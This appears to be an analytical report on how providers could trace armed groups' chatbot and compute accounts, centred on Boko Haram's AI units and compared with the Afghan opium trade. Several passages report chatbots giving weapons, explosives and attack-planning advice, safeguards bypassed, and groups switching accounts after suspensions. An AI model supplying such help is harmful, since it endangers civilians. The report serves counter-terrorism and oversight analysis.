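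The cost would depend on how thorough each check was. If a full ownership investigation cost $200 (an invented figure), a provider could easily afford one for a $17,280 rental, but it would make no sense for a student who pays $12 to rent one chip for four hours. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for every cloud customer and thorough ones above their threshold. To find armed groups, providers would also need to thoroughly check resellers and small customers who gave them a specific reason for suspicion.

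Egan and Heim point out that a provider can measure computing use from its billing records without reading anyone's code or data. This is a good answer to companies worried about trade secrets, but it doesn't help a journalist in Myanmar who is afraid to give her home address and identity number to a company that might be hacked or receive a government demand for them. Customer checks could also drive people who value privacy to providers in countries with looser rules, which is one reason Egan and Heim want other governments to adopt the same standards.

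Providers could look for a group's other accounts without sharing their full customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which shows two companies only the customers they have in common. American competition law may restrict such cooperation, though the authorities have said that companies may share information about cyber threats. The method also requires both companies to have recorded the same detail, such as a passport number, which a small reseller may never have asked for.

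## Tracing model access through accounts, resellers and trainers

A provider usually needs to know of one account before it can look for connected ones. Former members of Boko Haram have described a supply chain for chatbot access that runs from foreign trainers to fighters who pass their questions up to a commander. Their testimony is the fullest public evidence of how an armed group gets AI.

### What the former members described

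Antonia Juelich published her study, "God has helped us, and so will AI", on 10 July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 former members of the movement's two factions. One faction, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), belongs to Islamic State's international network. Its rival is known by the initials of its Arabic name, JAS.

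Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives visited their camps several times between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use AI. One session reportedly included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers supplied laptops with privacy and encryption tools, according to Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. Members also received accounts and paid subscriptions on several AI platforms. Former JAS members said they had learned from different jihadist contacts.

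Both factions then set up specialist units. ASIS International says these had between five and 20 people each, though one former JAS commander described a unit of 23 who worked in a solar-powered room. The units managed the accounts and subscriptions with help from contacts outside Nigeria who had links to Islamic State. They used chatbots from six companies (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) to get advice on weapons, explosives and tactics and to review attacks afterwards.

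Most fighters never used a chatbot themselves. They passed questions up to commanders or the unit, which sent back answers. Juelich explains in the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026) that the leaders rely heavily on coercion and don't trust their foot soldiers, so they also restrict phones and internet access.

### The same chain beside the opium map

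The table pairs each link with its closest counterpart in the opium trade. The last column suggests where evidence should exist, but nobody has published such records for Boko Haram.

| Link | What former members described | Closest counterpart in the opium trade | Records to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | Foreign operatives who taught in person and helped online | None | Border crossings, messages, contacts on captured phones |
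| Laptops | Machines that the trainers supplied | Pickup trucks that traffickers gave the Taliban | Serial numbers, shop receipts |
| Accounts | Logins and paid subscriptions, arranged with outside help | The trader who buys chemicals for a refinery | Sign-up details, payments, login history |
| Specialist unit | A small team with laptops and electricity | The refinery and its workers | Usage logs, captured laptops, internet bills |
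| Commanders and fighters | Questions passed up and answers passed down | Village commanders who passed a share of the levy upwards | Interviews, written questions, phone messages |

Trainers have no good counterpart in the opium trade, because opium farmers and refiners could learn their work locally. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI travels between armed groups by the same routes that have long carried weapons and drone skills. An investigator might therefore start with people known to have taught those skills and ask whether they now teach the use of AI too.

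The payment may also come from outside Nigeria. A Taliban tax collector had to take money from someone near the poppy field, but a contact in another country can pay for a subscription that a unit uses in a forest camp. The AI company may then have a payment record from one country and logins from another. This mismatch proves no more than it does with a rented server.

A chatbot unit is easier to hide than a heroin refinery because it needs no chemicals and produces no waste. But it needs an internet connection, so the mobile or satellite company may have records even if the AI company hasn't identified anyone.

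### How far the interviews can be trusted

Juelich seems to have interviewed the right people, whom ADF Magazine describes as mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Foot soldiers could have told her much less, because they generally had no access. She had also worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, though she says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust building.

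The 57 interviews average about two per person. Interviewing someone again allows the interviewer to return to a doubtful point but doesn't add an independent source. Former fighters may also misremember dates, exaggerate how advanced their group was or blame foreigners for what they did themselves.

Juelich writes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that she held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. She told the podcast that the interviews cover events from 2023 to early or mid-2025, but ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved in 2024. If the magazine is right, anything they said about 2025 was probably second-hand.

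Mansfield's rule in Afghanistan was to ask each person only about the part of the journey he knew at first hand, and it is useful here too. A commander who attended a training session can say that it happened and what equipment he saw, but he may not know who paid for the subscriptions. One former commander described the trainers only as "the white guys", which could fit people from many countries. The evidence for the units and training sessions is therefore stronger than the evidence for who organised and paid for them.

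Providers could check much of this against their records. If trainers set up accounts during a session, a company might find several created within a few hours of each other, perhaps on the same new laptops. No company appears to have published logs that confirm or contradict the former members' testimony.

The study also doesn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, and Juelich doesn't claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Her interviewees credited AI with a crucial role in arming drones, but they had also used the internet and had foreign help. They also said that people had died in experiments with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions, though it was unclear whether the instructions were wrong or the people carried them out badly.

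### The sceptics and the companies

Research on terrorist innovation gives good reasons to doubt that AI changes armed groups quickly. Broekaert and Clarke argue in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that groups usually go through flawed experiments before they use a new technology effectively. Islamic State's car bombs, for example, became more lethal through trial and error, but deteriorated towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many skilled engineers had been killed. Broekaert and Clarke found that Islamic State supporters used AI mostly for simple jobs such as propaganda and translation, and that its use in planning attacks was more often discussed than demonstrated.

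They wrote before Juelich published her study and looked at different evidence. They read the open channels of Islamic State's main chat server in five languages but left out private chats, so a closed training session in a Nigerian camp would not have shown up. They acknowledge that the small number of known plots reflects what researchers can see.

Sources disagree about whether supporters or the organisation itself takes up AI first. Broekaert and Clarke describe a pattern in which supporters experiment with a technology and the organisation endorses it later. In June 2025 the magazine of Islamic State's Afghan branch called AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. But Juelich's interviewees described organised training that began about two years earlier. If they are right, an investigator who waited for official propaganda to mention AI would have started far too late.

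Researchers disagree less about the effects so far. Tricia Bacon of American University told the podcast that AI improves some activities of some groups by perhaps 5%, 10% or at most 20%, though these figures are only impressions. Juelich agreed that the gains so far are mostly in efficiency, but thinks they could add up until a group solves a problem it could not solve before. Bacon also said al-Shabaab in Somalia seems to be behind Boko Haram, partly because American air strikes make its members wary of phones and the internet. But al-Shabaab belongs to al-Qaeda's network, so its slower progress is little evidence for or against Juelich's suggestion that Islamic State has probably trained other affiliates.

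AI companies told the New York Times that their safeguards had improved considerably since the period she studied, according to ASIS International. They probably have, but more recent tests suggest the problem isn't solved. Tech Against Terrorism found that models refused only 57% of prompts based on real terrorism cases. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that its investigators had used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans in covert tests. Juelich writes that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced them.

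Those tests measure what a model will answer. A company whose model often refuses could still miss that one group has a dozen accounts. Juelich told the podcast that the units kept accounts with several providers and that suspensions were more an inconvenience than a barrier.

### From one account to the rest

A provider that receives a credible lead, such as an email address on a captured phone, could trace the connected accounts in this order:

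1. Copy the sign-up details, payment records, login history and relevant conversations before anyone closes the account. Automatic deletion may otherwise destroy the evidence. Police can help by quickly sending a formal request to preserve it.
2. Search for accounts with the same payment card, recovery phone number or device. These are usually the strongest links.
3. Look for weaker links, such as a shared network address, similar login times or the same unusual question on the same day.
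4. Check for an ordinary explanation. The accounts may belong to an employer, a school, an internet café or a reseller.
5. Repeat the search from each new account, but only where the link is strong, and write down the reason for every link.
6. Preserve the few details that other companies would need to check their own records, and share them where the law allows.

The fifth step keeps the search from spreading to people with no connection to the group. Mobile operators often put many customers behind one network address, so a provider that followed every shared address would soon reach large numbers of unrelated people.

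Weak links can still be useful when combined. If 2,000 customers share an address and ten of them belong to the unit, only 0.5% of the customers matched by address are correct matches. If all ten also use a type of laptop that one in 100 of the other customers uses, about 20 innocent customers remain, and a third of the matches are correct. If the ten also share a login pattern found in one in 20 of the remaining innocent customers, only about one innocent customer is left, and roughly 91% of the matches are correct.

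These numbers are invented, and the calculation works only if the signs are independent. Accounts used at an internet café with identical laptops and fixed opening hours would match on all three signs, but the provider would be counting the shared café three times.

In the Boko Haram case, the most distinctive sign may be how an account is used. The units asked questions for other people, so one account might show many writing styles and an odd range of subjects, though a busy newspaper or aid office could look similar. Language would be a poor filter, since Juelich says members apparently wrote mostly in English and Arabic, which millions of other Nigerians use.

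Captured weapons offer a more precise test. Juelich reports that fighters bring unfamiliar weapons back to camp, where commanders type the model and serial number into a chatbot. If the Nigerian army gave providers the serial numbers of stolen weapons, the providers could search recent conversations for exact matches. No one appears to have tried this, and a match might come from an army mechanic. But the search would be far less intrusive than having staff read conversations from the whole region, and it could connect an account to a particular raid.

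### When the customer is a reseller

Some companies buy model access in bulk and resell it in their own products. Most are ordinary businesses, such as makers of homework apps. Others sell access without the developer's permission. In both cases, the developer may see only one customer when thousands of people are using the model, just as a cloud provider may see only the reseller that rents its chips.

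A reseller often looks different from a single user because it may send requests at all hours in dozens of languages. The provider should then ask which of the reseller's customers sent the suspicious requests. OpenAI encourages developers to attach a coded identifier for each end user to their requests. This lets OpenAI see when two requests came from the same person, while the reseller keeps the name. If the reseller has recorded only a throwaway email address, the customer's payment to the reseller may be the next lead.

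Published summaries of Juelich's study don't mention a commercial reseller. Contacts within the jihadist network seem to have arranged the accounts. That would make them more like the trafficker who supplied trucks than a shopkeeper who didn't know his customer. Such a contact has less reason than a reseller to keep business records, but he may have set up accounts for several groups. If the same card or device appeared on accounts in Nigeria and Somalia, investigators might be able to trace it to him.

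Tracing the trainers would probably be more useful than closing the Nigerian accounts. Juelich says the factions see a shortage of skilled people as their main limitation. They can open another account more easily than they can replace a trainer.

### What providers have already caught

AI companies can link accounts when they have enough information. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. It said shared payment methods and coordinated timing had helped it link the DeepSeek accounts. Anthropic also described an unauthorised reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

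That averages nearly 700 exchanges per account, with the same pattern across thousands of accounts. A unit like Boko Haram's might have ten or twenty accounts. Anthropic's success is good evidence that payment and timing can link accounts, but not that anyone would notice such a small group without a lead.

OpenAI and Google have published cases that began with known suspects. In February 2024 OpenAI worked with Microsoft to close accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. In January 2025 Google described how hackers its security analysts were already tracking had used Gemini. The hackers in both cases had left traces in earlier attacks, such as servers and email addresses, that the companies could compare with their own records.

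None of these cases involved an insurgent armed group. For Boko Haram, the equivalent of a hacker's known server would be a captured laptop or a trainer's phone number, which the Nigerian army is more likely to have than an AI company. Courts may also have some evidence. DW notes that security agencies seldom reveal how suspects used AI, but that court filings increasingly include suspects' chatbot conversations. These conversations mostly help with cases against individuals, who may have had only one account.

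### Why the evidence stays in separate companies

Each company sees only its own accounts, so Juelich wants governments and companies to set up a centre that combines their information. They could then recognise scattered misuse as one pattern.

Technology companies already share some information about terrorism through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Its members share digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos, so that one company can recognise a file another has found. Heath points out that this system focuses on content, not signs of model misuse. A chatbot conversation may never become a file that anyone posts. GIFCT (2025) also describes sessions where members' safety teams compared threats and practices, which could help people at two companies find each other when they have a lead.

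*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for a centre where companies and the US government could exchange classified information. The centre would start with biological risks and give priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies would report suspicious patterns, dangerous prompts and evidence of misuse by foreigners, but not identifiable user logs. The centre would stay separate from law enforcement.

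Those limits protect users and make companies more willing to take part, but they would remove much of what an investigator needs to trace an account. OpenAI could warn Google that a trained group was asking certain kinds of questions, but if it couldn't pass on the card number or recovery phone number, Google would have to find the group from scratch. A separate procedure for sharing these details about confirmed accounts, under a court order or a narrow legal exception, would be better than a general exchange of customer data.

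Companies also have legal reasons not to share what they find. Competition law limits cooperation between rivals, and Hersman notes that export rules may forbid companies to share weapons-related findings, so a company could face penalties for reporting them. Her proposed centre would also rely on staff with American security clearances, so it could hardly include DeepSeek. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the study led to calls for the United States and China to act together. Without some Chinese participation, an investigator would be missing one of the six services that former members named.

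AI companies' priorities are another obstacle. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that these companies have done much more about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats than about conventional attacks. Heath found a similar gap in the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, none of which treats terrorism as a separate risk. All three companies ban terrorist use, but a team looking mainly for someone making a virus might pay little attention to questions about a captured rifle.

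The proposed Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would help tracing only indirectly. According to Heath, it would require the US Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Department of Homeland Security, to report to Congress on terrorists' use of AI every year for six years. The reports could show which groups have received training, but the act would give model developers no new duties, and providers would not have to preserve an account or tell another company about it.

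### Is access to a model an export?

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because officials were worried about cyberattacks. Anthropic disputed the decision and said it was prompted by a narrow way around the model's safeguards. The company restored access at the end of June after reaching an agreement with the government.

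The episode showed that the US government can use export law to stop a company from offering a model, even when customers use it through the company's own servers. This goes further than the older American view that renting out computing power is not an export. But Hersman calls what happened a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went. An agreement doesn't settle whether each login by a foreign customer is an export.

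Withdrawing a model from everyone is also very different from refusing it to one armed group. The United States lists Boko Haram and ISWAP as terrorist organisations, so an American company that knowingly gave either a subscription would already risk prosecution for material support. If model access counted as an export, the company could also face civil penalties without proof that it knew who the customer was, which would give it a strong reason to check. But the registered customer might be a man in another country with a valid card and no criminal record, and a licence requirement would not reveal who was using his account. Export controls would also do little to stop a group from running an open-weight model on its own computer.

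The most useful part of export law for an investigator might be its five-year record-keeping rule, because a chatbot company may delete some account data much sooner. If the rule covered model access, police who found a laptop in 2028 might still learn who paid for the chatbot subscription used on it in 2026. The law would have to distinguish payment and login records from conversations, because keeping every customer's conversations for five years would create an enormous store of private information to trace a few dozen people.

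## Deciding what a trace proves and whether to act on it

If a provider traces a chatbot account to a man who knows a Boko Haram commander, it still hasn't shown that the commander used the account, or that using it did him any good. Accusations about armed groups tend to run several claims together, and investigators need different evidence for each:

1. The goods left the lawful channel. An inspector might find machines missing from a stock count, or a provider might find logins from someone other than its customer.
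2. A named intermediary handled them. Invoices, messages or payments have to connect that person to these particular goods, because a trader may have many customers.
3. An armed group received them. A captured machine is the best evidence, followed by a witness who saw the delivery.
4. The group used them. Usage logs or files on a captured laptop could show this, as could several members who describe the same thing independently.
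5. The use changed what the group could do. Investigators have to compare the group with how it operated before and rule out other explanations, such as new weapons or foreign instructors.

A conclusion becomes less certain with each uncertain step it depends on. Suppose an investigator is 90% sure that someone diverted a server. If someone did, he is 80% sure that a certain trader handled it, and if the trader did, 50% sure that it went to an armed group. The chance that all of this is true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. That is easily enough to justify calling the trader's supplier, but far too low to justify a public accusation.

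The table applies the five claims to the Taliban's levy on heroin refiners in Bakwa in early 2021, to the American chip-smuggling case Operation Gatekeeper, and to Boko Haram's chatbots.

| Claim | Levy in Bakwa | Operation Gatekeeper | Boko Haram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods left the lawful channel | Opium was already illegal, so the question is whether the money came from drugs. People in the business said it did | Proved: Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling | Likely: contacts abroad arranged accounts for fighters |
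| A named intermediary handled them | None needed, as refiners paid Taliban collectors directly | Proved for Hsu and his company | No public name |
| An armed group received them | Strong evidence from people in the business | No armed group alleged | Strong evidence from several former members |
| The group used them | Likely, but nobody followed this particular money | No evidence | Strong testimony, but no published logs |
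| The use changed what the group could do | Doubtful | No evidence | Not shown |

Operation Gatekeeper identified a smuggler but no armed group. The Boko Haram case has no named supplier, and even perfect evidence of what the fighters typed might not help to find one.

The last claim is the hardest to prove in every case. Mansfield estimates that drugs supplied only 9% of the taxes the Taliban collected in Nimroz in 2020. The group would have missed that money, but it could probably have kept fighting without it.

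### The bombing of Afghan drug laboratories

In November 2017, American commanders began bombing drug laboratories in Operation Iron Tempest, assuming this would seriously damage the Taliban's finances. *U.S. Military Ends Anti-Drug Campaign in Afghanistan* (Hennigan, 2019) says they borrowed the idea from air strikes on Islamic State's oil business. By August 2018 they reported that they and the Afghan air force had destroyed as many as 200 laboratories and denied the Taliban $46 million. The official figure the following January was $42 million, but SIGAR, the American watchdog, warned that nobody was checking on the ground what the strikes had destroyed.

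In *Denying Revenue or Wasting Money?*, Mansfield (2019) checked whether the bombed buildings had been laboratories. He and his colleagues studied 23 of the military's videos, found many of the buildings in satellite images and interviewed people who had owned or worked in them. Of the 21 buildings they investigated on the ground, 17 had been laboratories and four had not. On the first night of the bombing, bombs hit the home of Hajji Habibullah in Musa Qala and killed him, his wife, five of his children and a one-year-old grandchild. People said that Habibullah traded opium, but even if he did, that doesn't show that his house was a laboratory.

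Most of the real laboratories were idle when they were bombed. Refiners worked about half the time, when they had orders, and tried not to keep drugs on the premises. Only one of the people Mansfield's team interviewed reported losing any drugs. He said he lost 9 kilograms of opium and some chemicals, together worth about $2,200.

The official estimates were wrong mainly because of how the military calculated them. Officials assumed that every barrel in a laboratory would have produced $205,000 in revenue, and that the Taliban took 20% of it. For a laboratory with 120 barrels, this gives a loss of $24.6 million, including $4.9 million for the Taliban. Mansfield estimated the losses at a laboratory of this size that was working when the bombs hit it, the only clear example he found. Its operators might have lost up to $615,000, and the Taliban about $2,100 in tax.

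The 20% included a tax on the harvest, which farmers had already paid before the opium reached a refiner. To estimate future revenue, officials assumed that a refiner who lost a barrel would stop working, but an empty barrel cost less than $30 and refiners could replace a whole laboratory in three or four days. Because officials counted barrels, their estimate rose with nearly every successful strike, whether or not the Taliban lost anything. With a better model of the trade, officials would have known to look for a fall in what refiners paid.

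The strikes typically cost ten times as much as the damage they did. Some laboratory operators moved to neighbouring districts, and one went back to trading opium. In Gandam Raiz, shopkeepers asked the Taliban to move the laboratories away from the bazaar. Local people blamed the bombing for a fall in Helmand's opium price from as much as $135 to as little as $30 within a year. Mansfield is more cautious about blaming the bombing, because farmers had just grown a record crop and Iran's currency had lost much of its value.

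Military officials also argued that the campaign put pressure on the Taliban to negotiate, and said the strikes contributed to a ceasefire in 2018. This is possible, since bombing can frighten people out of proportion to the money they lose. But according to SIGAR's *Counter Threat Finance* (2021), an audit of American efforts against the Taliban's drug income, the evidence was anecdotal and the Defense Department didn't track what the strikes cost. A drug enforcement official told the auditors that the "proof of DEA's success is in the funding", but a programme can keep its budget without working.

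The US military stopped bombing Afghan drug labs after about a year. John Sopko, then the US special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction, called the campaign "probably a waste of resources", according to *US No Longer Using F-22s to Bomb Afghan Drug Labs, Watchdog Says* (2019).

### What followed the 2022 opium ban

The Taliban's own action against opium had a much larger effect. They banned poppy in April 2022, when that year's crop was already planted. The figures up to 2025 come from UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025), and those for 2026 come from Afghan Paper or are calculated from its numbers.

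| Year | Poppy in Afghanistan (hectares) | South-west | North-east | Farmers' income from opium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 233,000 | 169,791 | 4,920 | $1.36 billion |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 5,316 | 1,573 | $113 million |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 1,874 | 7,563 | $260 million |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 1,294 | 6,913 | $134 million |
| 2026 | 43,000 | At most about 10,000 | About 33,000 | $525 million |

The ban almost certainly caused the collapse in 2023. Cultivation fell by 95% in a single season, even though rising opium prices would normally encourage farmers to plant more. The later changes are harder to explain, because the survey figures can't show how much each possible cause mattered. UNODC attributed the decline in 2025 to drought as well as enforcement. For 2026 it reported that the ban seemed weaker and that better rain had raised yields, and Associated Press' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan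 poppy cultivation despite Taliban ban* (2026) adds that the agency blamed deepening poverty.

Farmers as a group lost 92% of their opium income in the first year of the ban, but people who still had opium in store gained as its price rose. A kilogram cost less than $100 before the ban and about $500 in 2026, so a trader who had kept a tonne could have made more than $400,000. Farmers who had sold their crop at harvest, or owed it to a trader, gained nothing from the higher price.

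Prices alone don't show who held the stocks, and it is easy to guess wrong. When the Taliban banned poppy in 2000, critics suspected that they held a large stockpile and wanted to raise its value. Felbab-Brown cites an estimate that the Taliban and major traffickers together held 3,000 tons. Mansfield points out that searches after the regime fell found no Taliban stockpiles, though farmers and some traders may well have had opium. The stocks that people held before the 2022 ban are now running out, so fewer of them can still profit from higher prices.

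Poppy growing also moved within Afghanistan. In 2024 the area under poppy rose almost fivefold in the north-east and fell by about two-thirds in the south-west. This is good evidence that the ban had more effect in some places than others, but not that the same farmers or traders moved.

Opium cultivation in Myanmar was growing before the Taliban announced their ban, which weakens the case that the ban displaced production from Afghanistan to Myanmar. UNODC traces the upward trend to 2020 and estimates that cultivation rose by a third in the 2022 season, to 40,100 hectares. Farmers had sown that crop before the announcement. Cultivation reached a ten-year high in 2025, but war and economic collapse after the 2021 coup are enough to explain much of the growth.

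Afghanistan's ban probably contributed to the growth of poppy farming in Myanmar. In 2024 and early 2025, European authorities seized heroin that they believed came from in or around Myanmar, in a market that Afghanistan used to supply. But Myanmar's farmers added only about 13,000 hectares of poppy between 2022 and 2025, while Afghan farmers gave up more than 220,000. Most buyers must have relied on stored opium, gone without or switched to something else.

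### Choosing a response to an AI case

Someone who finds an armed group's server or chatbot account has more options than a bomber crew targeting the opium trade. The benefits and drawbacks in the table are judgements based on the opium and chip cases, because there is no public record of how armed groups reacted to most of these measures.

| Response | Main benefit | Likely displacement | Cost to lawful users in the region |
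|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | May lead to trainers, payers and other accounts | Little, unless the group notices | Loss of privacy for people in contact with the suspect |
| Warn the supplier | Can stop the next delivery on limited evidence | To a less careful seller or reseller | Delays and refusals for similar customers |
| Cut off | Works at once for accounts and rented computing | To new accounts, other companies' models or open weights | Loss of service for anyone who shares the account or reseller |
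| Sanction | Reaches banks and suppliers in many countries | To new companies under relatives' names | Banks and AI companies may avoid the whole region |
| Prosecute | Can remove a person who is hard to replace | To another intermediary, if one has the skills | Usually small, if the defendant is the right person |

Watching is most useful when investigators know about one account but not who set it up. The ban on material support prevents an American company from knowingly leaving a listed group's account open out of curiosity. The company should take the case to the authorities immediately and agree with them on what happens next. If the conversations suggest that an attack is close, stopping it matters more than finding the trainer.

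A warning to the supplier needs the least proof and is the easiest to reverse. The supplier can hold an order for a week and ask who the customer is. A warning about a single server works only before delivery, since the supplier usually can't switch the machine off afterwards.

A company can close accounts quickly, but the group can get new ones almost as quickly. The Boko Haram units regarded suspensions as an inconvenience. Closing ten accounts achieves little if the unit has ten more the next morning, just as an airstrike achieves little if it destroys ten empty barrels. The company would learn more by measuring how long the unit goes without access, and whether it has to settle for a worse model, than by counting closed accounts. It should also close all confidently linked accounts at the same time, so that losing the first doesn't warn the people using the others.

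Closing an account can still help when the group moves to another one, because each new account needs a phone number and often a payment, which may give investigators another lead. But a group that switches to an open model on its own laptop is harder to watch, so a provider that can see much of what the group is doing should weigh that risk before closing its accounts.

Sanctions reach further, and can easily reach too far. In an interview with CTC Sentinel (2026), Felbab-Brown said that material support can be as little as a pencil and a cup of water. She thinks such rules have often failed to deprive terrorist groups of money but give governments leverage over the people and officials around a group. In theory, prosecutors could charge a firm that sends remittances to a Mexican family that a cartel extorts. An internet café in northern Nigeria could be in a similar position if its owner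 had to pay fighters to stay open. Cutting off that café would hurt its customers far more than the armed group.

The choice of defendant matters most in prosecution. Felbab-Brown argues that governments fighting cartels gain more in the long run by targeting the middle layer than by targeting the leaders. The argument seems to fit Boko Haram's trainers and the contacts who arrange its accounts. But prosecution is the slowest response and needs the strongest evidence, because a prosecutor has to prove what a particular person did and knew.

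### When a state protects the intermediary

All of this is much harder if the intermediary has friends in government. Suppose a trader imports servers for a militia that the local army uses against its enemies. Customs officers won't answer questions about him, and the police won't arrest him. If either suddenly offers to help, investigators should ask whom they want to arrest. Afghan strongmen used the 2004 anti-drug campaign against their rivals, and a protected chip trader might likewise welcome the police closing down his competitors.

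Foreign authorities can still act where the protector has no power. They can ask the manufacturer to stop supplying the trader, freeze money that passes through their banks or arrest him when he travels. Haji Bashar Noorzai, an Afghan trader who backed the early Taliban, flew to New York in 2005, where American agents arrested him. A court sentenced him to life in prison for heroin trafficking. In 2022, with the Taliban back in power, the United States released him in exchange for an American hostage, so even a life sentence may be cut short if the trader's allies come to power.

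Investigators could also publish what they know. This reaches people whom the protector can't control, which is the best argument for it. A heroin smuggler could look for another buyer, but someone who deals in advanced chips depends on a few manufacturers and their distributors, and they may refuse him once they know his name. Exposure can also embarrass a government that wants something from other countries. According to Mansfield, the Taliban's leaders wanted foreign governments to take them seriously, and they banned poppy in 2000 partly to answer the allegation that they lived off opium. The ban hurt mainly farmers, and the accusations continued.

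But publication warns the intermediary to destroy his records and may endanger witnesses. If a former fighter described a training session in detail, his old commanders could easily identify him. Exposure may also achieve nothing if everyone who could act already knows. American diplomats, for example, knew that their Afghan allies were trafficking heroin during the Soviet war. Later, official claims about the Taliban's drug money did not impress Afghans because, as Mansfield found, they had seen more government officials than Taliban asking for payments and trafficking drugs.

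Publishing therefore seems most worthwhile when the intermediary needs foreign suppliers or banks, and investigators have copied the records and protected their witnesses. A private warning to the supplier should usually come first, since it may stop the trade without alerting the protector. If that fails, investigators should publish only what they can prove. A serial number might show that a server captured from a militia once belonged to a ministry, but not that the minister ordered the transfer, because a corrupt officer could have sold it.
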